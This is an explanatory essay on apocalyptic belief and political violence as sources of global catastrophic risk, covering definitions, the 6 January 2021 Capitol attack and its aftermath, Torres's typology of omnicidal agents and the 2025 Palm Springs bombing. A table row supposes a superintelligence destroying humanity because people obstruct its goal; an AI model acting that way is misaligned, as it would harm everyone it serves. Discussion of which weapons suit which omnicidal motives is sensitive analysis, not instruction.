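# Apocalyptic ideology and political violence as sources of global catastrophic risk

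## The terms and the four positions

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that severely harms humanity across the world. Most research on it concerns dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and climate change. Fewer researchers have asked whether the risk also comes from apocalyptic religion, secular ideologies whose followers look forward to the collapse of society, and political violence in general. Some took up the question openly after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and they have not agreed on an answer. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because authors set minimum death tolls for a "global catastrophe" that differ by a factor of eighty or more.

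### How large a catastrophe has to be

A common starting point is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Bostrom and Cirkovic count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, even if some region of the world escapes it, but not if it kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, as a major earthquake might. They saw no need for a precise cut-off between these levels, but readers have tended to treat the upper figures as a minimum, as the risk researcher Seth Baum did in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009).

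Other authors set a much higher threshold. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a global catastrophe should mean the death of a tenth of the world's population, or 800 million of the eight billion people now alive. Atkinson had suggested a quarter in 1999. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, quote a version of the one-tenth rule that also counts "comparable damage" of other kinds. Still others define global catastrophe by loss of control. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, include disasters that governments and the private sector together could not contain, and the failure of critical global systems.

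The choice of threshold matters a great deal for political violence. Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list of past global catastrophes includes the two world wars, the Nazi genocides, Stalin's rule and the Taiping Rebellion of 1851–1864, a Chinese civil war whose rebel leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, organised political killing has caused several global catastrophes. If it is a tenth of the world's population, very little political killing counts, since even the Second World War killed only about 3% of the people then living. Anyone who thinks political violence is too small for the subject must either be using the higher threshold or be thinking of riots and bombings rather than wars and governments.

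Existential risk is the narrower idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition covers cases in which people survive, such as a collapse from which technology never recovers or a tyranny that never ends. Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher Toby Ord instead defined an existential catastrophe in 2015 as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. Greaves surveys both kinds of definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

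The two wordings lead to different conclusions if a tyranny takes over the world with a 90 percent chance of lasting forever, but by luck falls after a century. No existential catastrophe took place under Bostrom's wording, because humanity kept its potential, but under the other wording one took place the day the regime seized power. The choice of wording therefore affects how one judges fanatical governments, though it makes almost no difference to how one judges a car bomb.

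### Hazards and risk factors

A hazard is an event or process that could itself cause a catastrophe. Nuclear war is the standard example. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes it worse, without being the catastrophe. Climate change works largely in this way according to the philosopher Émile Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, who calls it a "context risk": drought, crop failure and migration raise the chance of conflict, including conflict between states with terrible weapons. (Many people would call climate change a hazard as well. The same thing can be both.)

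The size of a risk factor is a difference between two probabilities. If C is the catastrophe and F the factor, it is

P(C | F) − P(C | not F),

the chance of catastrophe in a world with the factor, minus the chance in a world that is otherwise the same but lacks it. To take invented numbers, suppose that domestic turmoil in a nuclear-armed country raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.1%. That is a tenth of a percentage point. If the war would kill 500 million people, it is also an expected loss of 500,000 lives a year. So a small factor can matter enormously, and this is the main attraction of the approach. The trouble is that nobody can observe the second world, and a tenth of a point is well below what anyone can measure. An argument of this form is easy to make about almost any social ill, and hard to check.

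Beard and Torres summarise a more detailed scheme by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, three scholars of disaster law and policy, that separates the hazard from vulnerability and exposure. When a supervolcano erupts, the hazard is the eruption, the vulnerability is a food supply that can fail, and the exposure is the worldwide loss of sunlight that links the two. Liu, Lauta and Maas add that a fairly small shock can bring down a society that is already vulnerable. Political violence might do damage by increasing vulnerability, since a country in the middle of a coup will probably be worse at distributing food or vaccines when something else goes wrong.

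### Political violence and terrorism

Political violence is violence meant to change or block political outcomes. It includes terrorism, assassination, riots and coups, whoever commits them and whatever their politics.

Terrorism is harder to define. US law defines it, for the State Department's annual reports, as premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by subnational groups or clandestine agents. Many scholars also require that the attacker intend to coerce, intimidate or send a message to a wider audience. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) point out that this requirement gives odd results in the extreme case: "if every human is dead, who would hear the message?" They therefore count any extremist violence by a non-state actor as terrorism, including acts that stricter definitions would class as mass murder. Their broader definition seems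 right for this subject, though it excludes governments, which did much of the killing on Bostrom and Cirkovic's list.

### Apocalyptic belief

An apocalyptic belief holds that the present world is about to end, or to change completely, in a final crisis. "Millenarian" and "millennial" are close relatives of the word and put the stress on the perfect age that follows. The historian Norman Cohn, whose *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) is the classic study, defined millenarian movements by the kind of salvation they expect, and gave it five marks:

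- it is collective, so that the faithful enjoy it as a group;
- it is terrestrial, and comes on this earth, not in a heaven elsewhere;
- it is imminent, and will come suddenly;
- it is total, and brings perfection where a reformer would hope for improvement;
- it is miraculous, and needs supernatural help.

The story that goes with these beliefs varies little. A review of Cohn's work in The New York Review of Books describes a time of war, plague and false prophets, followed by a new heaven and a new earth, with endless bliss for a devout minority and great suffering for their enemies. The scholar of religion Catherine Wessinger calls the view that the old world must perish before the new one can arrive "catastrophic millennialism."

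*Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* (2009), the British Academy's memoir of Cohn's life, records that he also traced the apocalyptic beliefs of secular movements, Nazism and Communism, back to medieval heresy. This strains his own definition, because a Marxist revolutionary expects no miracle. The secular versions keep the rest of the pattern: a corrupt order, one last struggle, and a chosen group that survives it.

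Frances Flannery, another scholar of religion, has tried to identify which versions of the pattern lead to violence. Her *Understanding the Insurrection at the Capitol* (2021) sets out parts of a formula from her 2016 book on apocalyptic terrorism. In this formula, believers hold that the ordinary world is broken and under the influence of evil, that the righteous are oppressed while the wicked flourish, and that a good world is coming. They think they have special authority for these beliefs from a revelation that outsiders reject, and they see a particular group of people as evil.

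The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, on whom Torres draws, names three conditions that make people more likely to see a real crisis in cosmic terms: the crisis threatens their group's basic identity and dignity, they find losing unthinkable, and they cannot solve the problem by ordinary human means. None of these conditions involves scripture, which may be why the pattern appears in such different places.

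Justin Meggitt would prefer to drop the phrase "apocalyptic terrorism" altogether or, failing that, to use it far more narrowly. He names Flannery's book among those that claim too much for the label. *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* argues that writers on terrorism use "apocalyptic" as a synonym for "religious" and assume that an apocalyptic belief must govern everything else a person does. The second complaint is more serious, because someone can believe that the end is near and still plant a bomb over land, revenge or an election.

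### Waiting for the end and bringing it about

Many people expect the apocalypse within their lifetimes and harm nobody. They differ from the dangerous few mostly in what they believe about their own role in the end of the world. Passive believers wait for God or history to bring it about, while active believers think they must do so themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman hold that only active believers are dangerous, since passive believers are generally content to prepare.

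Flannery's example shows how small the doctrinal difference can be. Many Christian fundamentalists expect the rapture, in which God lifts the faithful out of the world before a period of tribulation, so they have no fighting to do. Followers of Christian Identity, a racist teaching that white people are the true Israel, reject the rapture. They expect to be on earth throughout the tribulation, at war with their enemies, and regard their armies as indispensable to God's success.

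Even so, an active believer need not be violent. A missionary may preach to hasten the end, believing that Christ will return once every nation has heard the gospel. Flannery therefore adds redemptive violence, the conviction that killing or dying for the cause is itself good. She considers a Christian Identity group likely to turn violent when it holds both beliefs. Her example of someone who held all of these beliefs is Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. She judges that the Branch Davidians, the sect whose compound near Waco burned down during a federal siege in 1993, were fervent believers who did not yet pose that kind of threat.

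She made that judgement years afterwards, knowing how each case had ended. Her scheme is probably more useful for describing violent groups than for identifying them beforehand. Groups can also change, since believers who were waiting quietly may decide, under siege or after a failed prophecy, that it is time to act.

Passive belief may do a different kind of harm. In his chapter on millennial thinking in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, James Hughes warns that it can lead people to disengage from society. Someone who is sure that the end is coming has little reason to work on preventing it. That would make passive belief a risk factor, but a far more diffuse one than terrorism.

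### Error and terror

Catastrophic-risk researchers approached human causes through technology. The cosmologist Martin Rees argued in *Our Final Century* (2003) that individuals or small groups with advanced tools could soon do damage on a scale once possible only for governments. He called the two ways this might happen error and terror. It would be error if a laboratory altered a virus to study pandemics and accidentally let it escape, and terror if a group released the same virus on purpose. Natalie Jones, in a chapter of the volume by Beard and colleagues, traces this distinction from Rees's book and Bostrom's 2002 paper, which similarly separated accidents from deliberate acts of destruction, to Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

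Torres made the distinction more exact by basing it on what the agent intends, regardless of how bad the result is. A doomsday cult that accidentally releases its pathogen while preparing for the chosen day has therefore caused a catastrophe by error, however murderous its plans. Torres also complained that the field had studied the tools closely and the people hardly at all, and offered a thought experiment to show why this was a mistake. One world has many species-destroying technologies but peaceful, compassionate inhabitants, while another has a single such technology and a population of warmongers. The first world is more dangerous if we consider only the tools, but the second is clearly more dangerous once we also consider the inhabitants.

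Jones accepts that this work on individuals has been valuable but thinks it is incomplete, because people act within political and economic systems that shape what they want and what they can do. Since about 2018, more researchers have studied those systems and the slow damage that no single person causes, whether through malice or by mistake.

The older sorting leaves an awkward gap where most political violence falls. A crowd that storms a parliament wants to change who governs. It has no wish to end the world and no weapon that could do so, which rules out terror in Rees's sense, and it hardly acts by mistake either. Researchers can close the gap in several ways, and four positions have emerged:

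- The intention to end the world is a hazard in itself, because sooner or later someone who has it may get hold of the means.
- Fanatics are dangerous on a global scale chiefly when they control a state, with its armies, its police and perhaps its nuclear weapons.
- Political violence matters mainly as a risk factor, because it weakens the institutions that guard against other catastrophes.
- Political violence, however grave, is too small or too local to be a global catastrophic risk, and the field should leave it out.

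## The attack on the US Capitol, 6 January 2021

On 6 January 2021, several thousand supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes that confirmed his defeat in the presidential election. They stopped the count for about six hours.

### From the election to the count

Joe Biden won the election of November 2020 by 306 electoral votes to 232. Trump refused to concede, blamed fraud, and with his allies brought about sixty lawsuits, nearly all of which failed. The remaining formal step was for a joint session of Congress, chaired by Vice President Mike Pence, to count the states' electoral votes on 6 January. Trump pressed Pence to throw out the votes of several states that Biden had won. As the session opened at 1 p.m., Pence released a letter declining to do so, according to the timeline in Michigan Public's *How One of the Darkest Days in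 American History Unfolded* (2021).

The fullest account of the attack is the *Final Report* (2022) of the House January 6 Select Committee, which had seven Democratic and two Republican members. Tens of thousands of people had come to hear Trump speak at the Ellipse, a park near the White House. Meanwhile, the committee found, members of the Proud Boys, a far-right group known for street fighting, marched to the Capitol and prepared to attack it. At about 12:53 p.m., a crowd there pushed through the first police barrier.

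Trump, who was still speaking, told the audience to go to the Capitol, "and I'll be there with you" (Mascaro, 2026, *Fifth anniversary of the Jan. 6 attack brings fresh division*). He went back to the White House instead and stayed there. In the speech he also asked the audience to make their voices heard "peacefully and patriotically", which his defenders quote, and later to "fight like hell", which his critics quote.

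Shortly after 2:10 p.m. rioters smashed windows and climbed into the Capitol. The Senate broke off its debate, and guards hurried Pence away, along with the aide who carried the vice-president's nuclear satchel. Some in the crowd chanted for Pence to be hanged. A makeshift gallows outside reminded scholars who study the far right of *The Turner Diaries*, a neo-Nazi novel. At 4:17 p.m. Trump posted a video telling the rioters to go home and repeating his claim that the election was stolen.

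Police and National Guard troops had cleared the building by early evening, and the Senate resumed at about 8 p.m. Some 130 Republican lawmakers still voted to reject the results from certain states. They were well short of a majority, and at about 3:40 the next morning Pence declared Biden the winner.

### Deaths, injuries and prosecutions

Five people died during the attack or soon after it. A Capitol Police officer shot Ashli Babbitt, a Trump supporter, as she tried to climb through a door near the House chamber. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide, the usual finding when one person's intentional act kills another (The Washington Times, 2021). The ruling does not imply a crime, and prosecutors declined to charge the officer. Two other Trump supporters, Kevin Greeson and Benjamin Phillips, died of heart disease, and a third, Roseanne Boyland, died of amphetamine intoxication.

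The fifth was Brian Sicknick, a police officer who fought the rioters, collapsed that evening and died the next day. The medical examiner found that he had died of natural causes after two strokes, but added that the events of 6 January had played a role in his condition. Early news stories that rioters had killed him with a fire extinguisher were false. Several other officers died later, some by suicide.

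Rioters assaulted more than 140 police officers and caused losses of over $2.8 million, according to the Justice Department's *48 Months Since the Jan. 6 Attack on U.S. Capitol* (2025). It was the department's last full tally before Trump returned to office:

| Stage of the cases, early January 2025 | Approximate number of people |
| --- | --- |
| Charged in federal court | 1,583 |
| Charged with assaulting, resisting or obstructing police | 608 |
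| Charged with seditious conspiracy | 18 |
| Pleaded guilty to a felony | 327 |
| Pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours | 682 |
| Convicted at a contested trial | 221 |
| Convicted on agreed facts | 40 |
| Sentenced to jail or prison | 667 |
| Sentenced to home detention | 145 |

Seditious conspiracy, the most serious of these charges, means agreeing to use force against the authority of the United States. Four people pleaded guilty to it and juries convicted ten more. More than half of all those convicted had pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours, such as trespass or disorderly conduct. The crowd therefore included some people who had planned to stop the transfer of power by force and many more who had followed others into the building.

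### Who took part

Nearly all the evidence about the participants comes from court records, which cover a fraction of the crowd. Lawfare editor Katherine Pompilio says estimates put the number of participants above 10,000 (Wittes, Pompilio and Patja, 2026, *The Jan. 6 Pardonee Crime Wave with Katherine Pompilio*, podcast). If so, prosecutors charged at most about one in six. They also had good reason to look hardest for people who had hit officers or planned ahead, so figures for defendants probably overstate the share of committed militants in the crowd.

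Even among defendants, members of organised groups were a small minority. Robert Pape and Keven Ruby of the University of Chicago examined 193 early arrests and found that 89% of those arrested had no apparent tie to any militant organisation. Two years later, when over 1,000 people had been charged, The Gander's *Here’s Where the Jan. 6 Criminal Proceedings Stand* (2023) reported that 15% had known extremist connections.

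START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reached a much higher figure. Its team linked at least 280 defendants, or 35%, to "extremist groups or conspiratorial movements", according to Maryland Today's *A ‘Supercontagion’ of Dangerous Groups Converged at the Capitol*. Most of the gap probably arises because START counted people who followed a conspiracy theory online without joining a group, while Pape and Ruby did not.

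Most defendants who belonged to organised groups were Proud Boys, according to Maryland Today's *New Report Details Extremist Group Proud Boys’ Leading Role*. The other most important group was the Oath Keepers, an antigovernment militia that recruited soldiers and police officers. Both groups had an influence on the day far out of proportion to their numbers. Juries convicted leaders of both of orchestrating violent plots to keep Trump in power, and a Proud Boy, Dominic Pezzola, broke one of the first windows with a stolen police shield.

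START's *Radicalization in the Ranks* (2024) found that 231 of the defendants, about 15%, had served in the US military. That is roughly double the 7% of the whole population who are veterans, but the gap would be smaller in a comparison with American men alone, because most defendants were men, as are most veterans. A more telling difference is in the defendants' ties to groups such as the Proud Boys and Oath Keepers. *This is War*, from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, found such ties among 37% of the defendants with military experience, about four times the rate among the others.

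Evidence on motives is more limited. In 2022 Joan Donovan, Kaylee Fagan and Frances Lee of Harvard's Shorenstein Center read the court documents of 417 defendants. The two most common motives were support for Trump and belief that the election was fraudulent, at about 21% each. A wish for civil war or armed revolution came third at nearly 8%. These figures are low for a crowd that had assembled under the slogan "Stop the Steal", and they reflect what the court documents recorded. Prosecutors quoted statements that helped prove intent, and defendants awaiting sentence had an incentive to present themselves as misled.

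### Apocalyptic belief in the crowd

The belief that the election was stolen is a belief about a crime, and someone who holds it may conclude that force is justified without expecting a final crisis or a new world. It was also very widespread. Polls over the following years regularly found that around two-thirds of Republicans doubted Biden's victory. Some people at the Capitol did hold apocalyptic ideas, and they are well documented in photographs because they tended to carry flags and wear horns and costumes.

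The best known came from QAnon, a movement that grew out of anonymous posts by a supposed government insider, "Q", beginning in 2017. Followers believed that Trump was secretly at war with a ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers in high office. They expected him to defeat the ring soon in "the Storm", a day of mass arrests and executions, followed by a "Great Awakening". This fits all of Norman Cohn's marks of a millenarian movement except the last, that salvation comes by supernatural means, because QAnon's followers expected soldiers and military courts to bring it about.

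QAnon was also a mostly passive belief system. Its slogan was "trust the plan", and followers had only to wait. On 6 January, some stopped waiting or thought that the wait was over. Babbitt had written the day before that "the storm is here". Jacob Chansley, the "QAnon Shaman", entered the Senate chamber in horns and face paint and, according to prosecutors quoted by CBS News, left a note on the dais that read "It's Only A Matter of Time. Justice Is Coming!" He was apparently still expecting someone else to deliver that justice, even inside the building.

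Early in the arrests, Maryland Today reported that START's researchers had counted 31 QAnon followers among the people charged over the attack. That is 2% of the final total of 1,583, but the true share was surely higher, because the count missed everyone the FBI found later. Far more people accepted the movement's ideas than committed crimes for it. In a March 2021 PRRI poll, 20% of Americans agreed that a storm was coming soon that would sweep away the elites in power. Michael Jensen, who led the START project, describes QAnon as having "a low base rate of offense".

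Prophecy also played a part in the attack. Several charismatic preachers with large followings had prophesied that Trump would win a second term, and some stood by this after the election. On 12 December 2020 a rally called the Jericho March brought Christians to Washington to pray, blow ram's horns and circle government buildings, as Joshua's army in the Bible circled Jericho until its walls fell. The organisers called supporters back for 5 and 6 January. Speakers used the language of spiritual warfare, the belief that prayer is combat against demons who hold power over people and institutions. In the Senate chamber, Chansley led a prayer thanking God for allowing the United States "to be reborn".

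Nobody seems to have counted how many of the rioters thought in these terms. The pictures of crosses and horns are a poor guide, because the same vocabulary is routine in charismatic churches, where "doing battle" with a demon almost always means praying. The vocabulary should still be taken seriously. For people who had heard that God promised Trump the victory, Biden's inauguration would be a defeat for God, and Mark Juergensmeyer's condition that losing must be unthinkable closely fits their position.

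The militias talked of civil war. Two days after the election, Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers, wrote to associates that "We aren't getting through this without a civil war." He also spoke at the December rally, where he urged Trump to call out the military and warned of "a much more desperate, much more bloody war" if he did not. Members of the group kept rifles at a hotel across the river in Virginia on 6 January but never brought them to the Capitol. Whether any of this counts as apocalyptic is debatable. Rhodes expected a terrible struggle between patriots and traitors, but his aim was to keep a particular president in office, which is an ordinary political goal. The Harvard figure of nearly 8% is the closest we have to a measure of how common such talk was, but it includes anyone who spoke of revolution, whether or not they expected it to bring about a new world.

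### The clemency of January 2025

Trump won the 2024 election, and on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, he granted clemency to everyone convicted over the attack. Just Security's *Trump's January 6 Pardons and Assaults on Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) reports that he pardoned all but 14 of them. The 14, all Proud Boys or Oath Keepers, received commutations, which ended their sentences but left their convictions in place. Trump also ordered the attorney general to seek the dismissal of roughly 450 pending cases.

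President Trump said that his clemency for the Capitol defendants ended "a grave national injustice". The sentencing record gives that claim little support. By December 2023 judges had given lighter sentences than prosecutors requested in 82% of 719 resolved cases, according to The Intercept's *Federal Judges Have Shown Leniency in Nearly All Jan. 6 Cases* (2024). *Fischer v. United States* (2024) gives it stronger support, because the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had read an obstruction law too broadly. They had used that law against some 259 defendants whose cases were pending or closed at the time of the ruling. All of them also faced other charges, so the ruling by itself cleared nobody.

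In April 2026 the Justice Department asked the courts to erase the convictions that the commutations had left in place. Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, dismissed the Proud Boys case on 10 July while calling the attack "a perilous event", as ABC News' *Judge tosses remnants of Proud Boys seditious conspiracy case* (2026) reports. On 4 August Judge Amit Mehta, an Obama appointee, dismissed the Oath Keepers case, the last of the prosecutions that the clemency covered. Mehta wrote that he had no choice, and that the outcome "diminishes the gravity of that day", according to ABC News' *Judge criticizes the Justice Department as he dismisses Jan. 6 seditious conspiracy* (2026).

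On the night before the attack, someone left pipe bombs near the headquarters of both main parties. The FBI arrested a Virginia man in December 2025, and his case continues. Investigators say he told them that someone had to speak up for people who thought the election was stolen. WTOP News' *Trump's pardons for Jan. 6 rioters don't apply to DC pipe bomb* (2026) reports a judge's ruling that the pardons do not cover him.

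Critics of the clemency predicted that some of those released would commit new crimes, and some have. In *The Jan. 6 Pardons*, Pompilio (2026) counted at least 97 recipients, almost one in 16, who had been arrested or charged over separate matters since the attack. Most of those cases have ended in conviction. By her overlapping categories, 41 people were involved in violent crimes, 28 in gun crimes and 14 in sex crimes. A few cases were political, including a plan to assassinate law enforcement officials and politicians, but many, such as those involving drunk driving and domestic assault, had no evident connection with politics.

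The total is probably too low, because Pompilio had to search local court records name by name, and an earlier count by the watchdog group CREW had reached only 40. But it covers more than five years, four of them before the clemency. Only five of the 97 would still have been in prison at the time of their alleged offences if Trump had not released them. In most of the gun cases, FBI agents found the weapons while searching homes in connection with the attack itself. WHYY's *Criminal records of Jan. 6 rioters pardoned by Trump include rape* documents that some recipients also had long criminal records before 2021. We can't tell whether one in 16 is unusually high without the rate for other American men of similar age and background. So the count shows that clemency went to some dangerous people, but it is much weaker evidence on whether clemency emboldened anyone.

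### The fifth anniversary and the dispute over the name

No official event marked the fifth anniversary in January 2026. Democrats in Congress held a hearing with witnesses to the violence. Enrique Tarrio, the former Proud Boys leader whose 22-year sentence Trump had ended with a pardon, led supporters along the rioters' route to honour Babbitt and others who had died. A plaque for the police who defended the Capitol had still not gone up.

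The White House's *January 6* (2026), a web page marking the day, describes the event as a "peaceful protest turned tragedy". Fox News (2026) reports that the page accuses Democrats of having "staged the real insurrection" by certifying an election it calls fraudulent. Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House in 2021, replied that the event had been "an attempted coup".

People have disagreed since the attack about whether to call it an "insurrection". In 2021 two Senate committees left the word out of their joint report, except in quotations and footnotes, to keep the support of both parties, according to KESQ's *Senate report reveals new details about security failures*. Others used it, including the House when it impeached Trump (the Senate acquitted him) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, in the title of its statement. Trump's defenders often point out that prosecutors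 never charged anyone under the federal insurrection law, though prosecutors did win convictions for seditious conspiracy.

"Riot" describes what most people in the building did but leaves out the planning. "Coup" depends on what Trump intended, which no trial settled because the special counsel Jack Smith dropped the case against him after the 2024 election. "Peaceful protest" is hard to reconcile with the assaults on 140 officers. The White House also holds that there was no evidence of armed rebellion. Few rioters carried guns, but prosecutors proved in court that people on the Capitol grounds had firearms, tasers, axes, a sword and many improvised clubs.

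House Republicans have put more weight on security. *Report of Investigation*, a counter-report to the Select Committee's work by Banks, Davis and colleagues, blamed failures by the Capitol's leadership and police for leaving the building exposed. The criticism has considerable merit, and the Senate committees had also found serious failures. However, these failures explain why the crowd was able to enter the building, not why it came to the Capitol.

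Another claim was that the government had staged the attack. In a 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans thought it definitely or probably true that the FBI had instigated it, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds no proof of undercover FBI agents at Jan. 6 attack* (2024). The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found no evidence that any undercover FBI employees were in the crowds. His office (DOJ OIG) reported that the FBI had 26 informants in Washington that day but had sent only three of them. Four of the 26 entered the Capitol and another 13 entered the restricted area around it. The FBI had not authorised any of the informants to break the law or told them to encourage others to do so.

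Horowitz did fault the FBI for never asking its field offices before the attack what their informants knew, and for wrongly telling Congress afterwards that it had. Two Republican senators, Grassley and Johnson (2025), complained that Horowitz had still not answered all their questions about the informants.

Some of Trump's opponents suspected that the Pentagon had deliberately held back the National Guard, whose troops took more than three hours to arrive. The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in November 2021 that officials had not delayed or obstructed the response. Some Guard officers dispute that finding.

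## People who want to end the world

In 2016 Émile Torres argued that researchers should treat the wish to end the world as a hazard in itself. Torres calls the danger posed by the person or group who would use a destructive technology "agential risk". A weapon is dangerous only as part of an "agent-tool coupling", in Torres's term, just as a nuclear launch requires both a missile and someone willing to launch it. Torres also compared a peaceful world full of weapons with a warlike world that has only one. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres 2016), published later that year, gives a starker version in which nearly everyone in the peaceful world has access to weapons that could destroy it. In the other world only a quarter of the people can reach the single weapon, but they are psychopaths, so it is still the worse place to live. This conclusion depends on every inhabitant of the peaceful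 world being peaceful. If a few per million were not, near-universal access to such weapons would probably make that world the more dangerous of the two. Torres has a similar worry about our own world, where a tiny number of people could decide what happens to everyone if weapons become powerful enough and easy enough to get.

### The doomsday button

Torres imagines a future in which every citizen has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. Most violent people would not, because their goals depend on people surviving. The Irish Republican Army wanted a united Ireland, and North Korea's leaders want to stay in power. Even suicide bombers usually die to help a group or nation survive.

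Someone who sets out to cause human extinction must want everyone else to die and accept their own death too. Torres describes such a person as both suicidal and omnicidal. People could cause lesser disasters with less extreme motives. A person could try to cripple civilisation permanently without wanting to kill anybody, and a tyrant who seized the whole world would want people alive to rule. Torres calls such outcomes "stagnation" and counts them as existential catastrophes too.

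The 2016 typology has five kinds of agent who might bring about one outcome or the other:

| Type of agent | Torres's examples | Why they might do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | None existed in 2016 | People are in the way of its goal |
| Idiosyncratic actors | The two Columbine school killers of 1999 | Revenge or a private grievance |
| Ecoterrorists | James Lee; Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | To save nature from humanity or from industry |
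| Religious terrorists | Islamic State | To bring on the final battle |
| Rogue states | North Korea | To rule, perhaps permanently |

Torres asks whether several of the people in the table would press the button. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would have. They hoped to outdo the Oklahoma City bombing, and their propane bombs could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if they had worked. Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010 and demanded that humans stop having babies, would "probably" have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants much the same result as Lee but rejects violence and coercion, so it presumably would not.

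Nobody can check these guesses, and people also say they would press a button without ever acting on it. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola, who said he would press one and "sacrifice myself without hesitating" if millions of people would die. Linkola was a fisherman and essayist, not a terrorist. The button test is better for ruling people out, because it shows why nearly all political terrorists would gain nothing from extinction.

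Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. Violent apocalyptic movements generally expect to survive the disaster. Islamic State expected a Muslim army to triumph, and even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, thought its members would survive. The groups that sought death directed their violence at their own members. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who killed themselves in 1997 believed they were leaving for a spacecraft, and they harmed no one else.

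Torres reports this pattern but doesn't really explain it. One likely reason is that a movement can recruit more easily by promising its members survival or escape to a better world than by promising everyone's death. The two kinds of group may still differ less than they seem to. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that some believers accept the end of all physical life because they trust that they will live on in another form. Such believers could try to kill everyone without thinking of it as suicide.

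### Motives that a group could share

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. Someone might come to want this through despair, delusion, or a private belief system that makes sense to nobody else. They take some comfort in the fact that one person would find it much harder to do existential harm than a group would. Members of a group normally have to share its aim, and few ideologies could unite people around the death of everyone, though Kallenborn and Ackerman name three that might.

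One motive for wanting to end the world has been called cathartic utopianism. Its dangerous form is active apocalyptic belief, which appears in several religions and among groups that expect extraterrestrials to rescue them. One example is the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an American Christian militia of the 1970s and 1980s. According to FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, the militia's leader, James Ellison, believed that Christ would return only after a race war. He could therefore try to bring about that return by starting one.

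Extreme environmentalists call for the end of humanity, or at least of civilisation, for the sake of other living things. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto describes humans as an "alien species" and a "cancer". In 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* appealed for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and spare every other species. Neither led to an attempt to wipe out humanity. Torres expected this extremism to grow as the environment deteriorates, and thought that someone who made such an attempt might resemble the known members of the Earth Liberation Front, who were often well educated and good with technology.

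Strong negative utilitarianism is the least familiar of the three. Ordinary utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Strong negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible and think no amount of happiness can make up for it. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that, on this view, a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so. He meant this "benevolent world-exploder" as an objection to the theory. Many philosophers have found the objection strong, but a reader already convinced that life is mostly pain may accept the conclusion instead.

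Motive affects the choice of weapon, which is one practical reason to study it. A negative utilitarian should want a weapon that either kills everyone or does nothing, because anything in between might leave billions of people injured and starving. Torres thought that self-replicating nanorobots, if anyone ever built them, would suit such a person best. Kaczynski wanted to end industrial civilisation but leave people alive, so an epidemic or a nuclear war would have suited someone like him better. Police and intelligence agencies could in principle use these links between motive and weapon to decide which groups to monitor for each technology.

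### The Palm Springs bombing

Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 that no violent non-state actor had yet explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as a platform. On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself, injured four other people and destroyed the building.

Prosecutors attributed the attack to Bartkus's "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which they explained as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. Their account appears in the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, which draws on an affidavit from June 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bartkus apparently did not use "pro-lifers" to mean opponents of abortion. He seems to have chosen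 the clinic because it helps people to have children.

Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, explains how these ideas are related. Anti-natalists believe that having children is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar makes the best-known argument for this, which is that a person who is never born is spared all pain and misses no pleasure, because nobody exists to miss it. Efilists (from "life" spelled backwards) extend this to every creature that can suffer and want all such life to end. Pro-mortalists add that it is better to die sooner than later. Benatar's argument is about whether to create people and does not justify killing them, and most anti-natalists argue for their views online without turning to violence.

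The American Spectator quotes a passage in which Bartkus called himself and a close friend who had recently died "negative utilitarians", though the Justice Department's statement does not mention negative utilitarianism. Public Seminar's *Lonely Anti-Natalists and Radical Vegans* (2025) finds a utilitarian wish to reduce suffering at the core of his writings. He also wrote of "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life." Kallenborn and Ackerman's remark was fair when they made it but needs amending, because at least one bomber has since called himself a negative utilitarian, and he was suicidal and, if we take him at his word, omnicidal.

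It is less clear how far the philosophy drove him, because his friend's death had also left him distraught. He had tried to livestream the explosion, and GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, interprets the bombing largely as an attempt to publicise efilism. That would make it fairly ordinary terrorism. It made no sense as a way of reducing suffering, since it hurt people and did nothing to stop births elsewhere.

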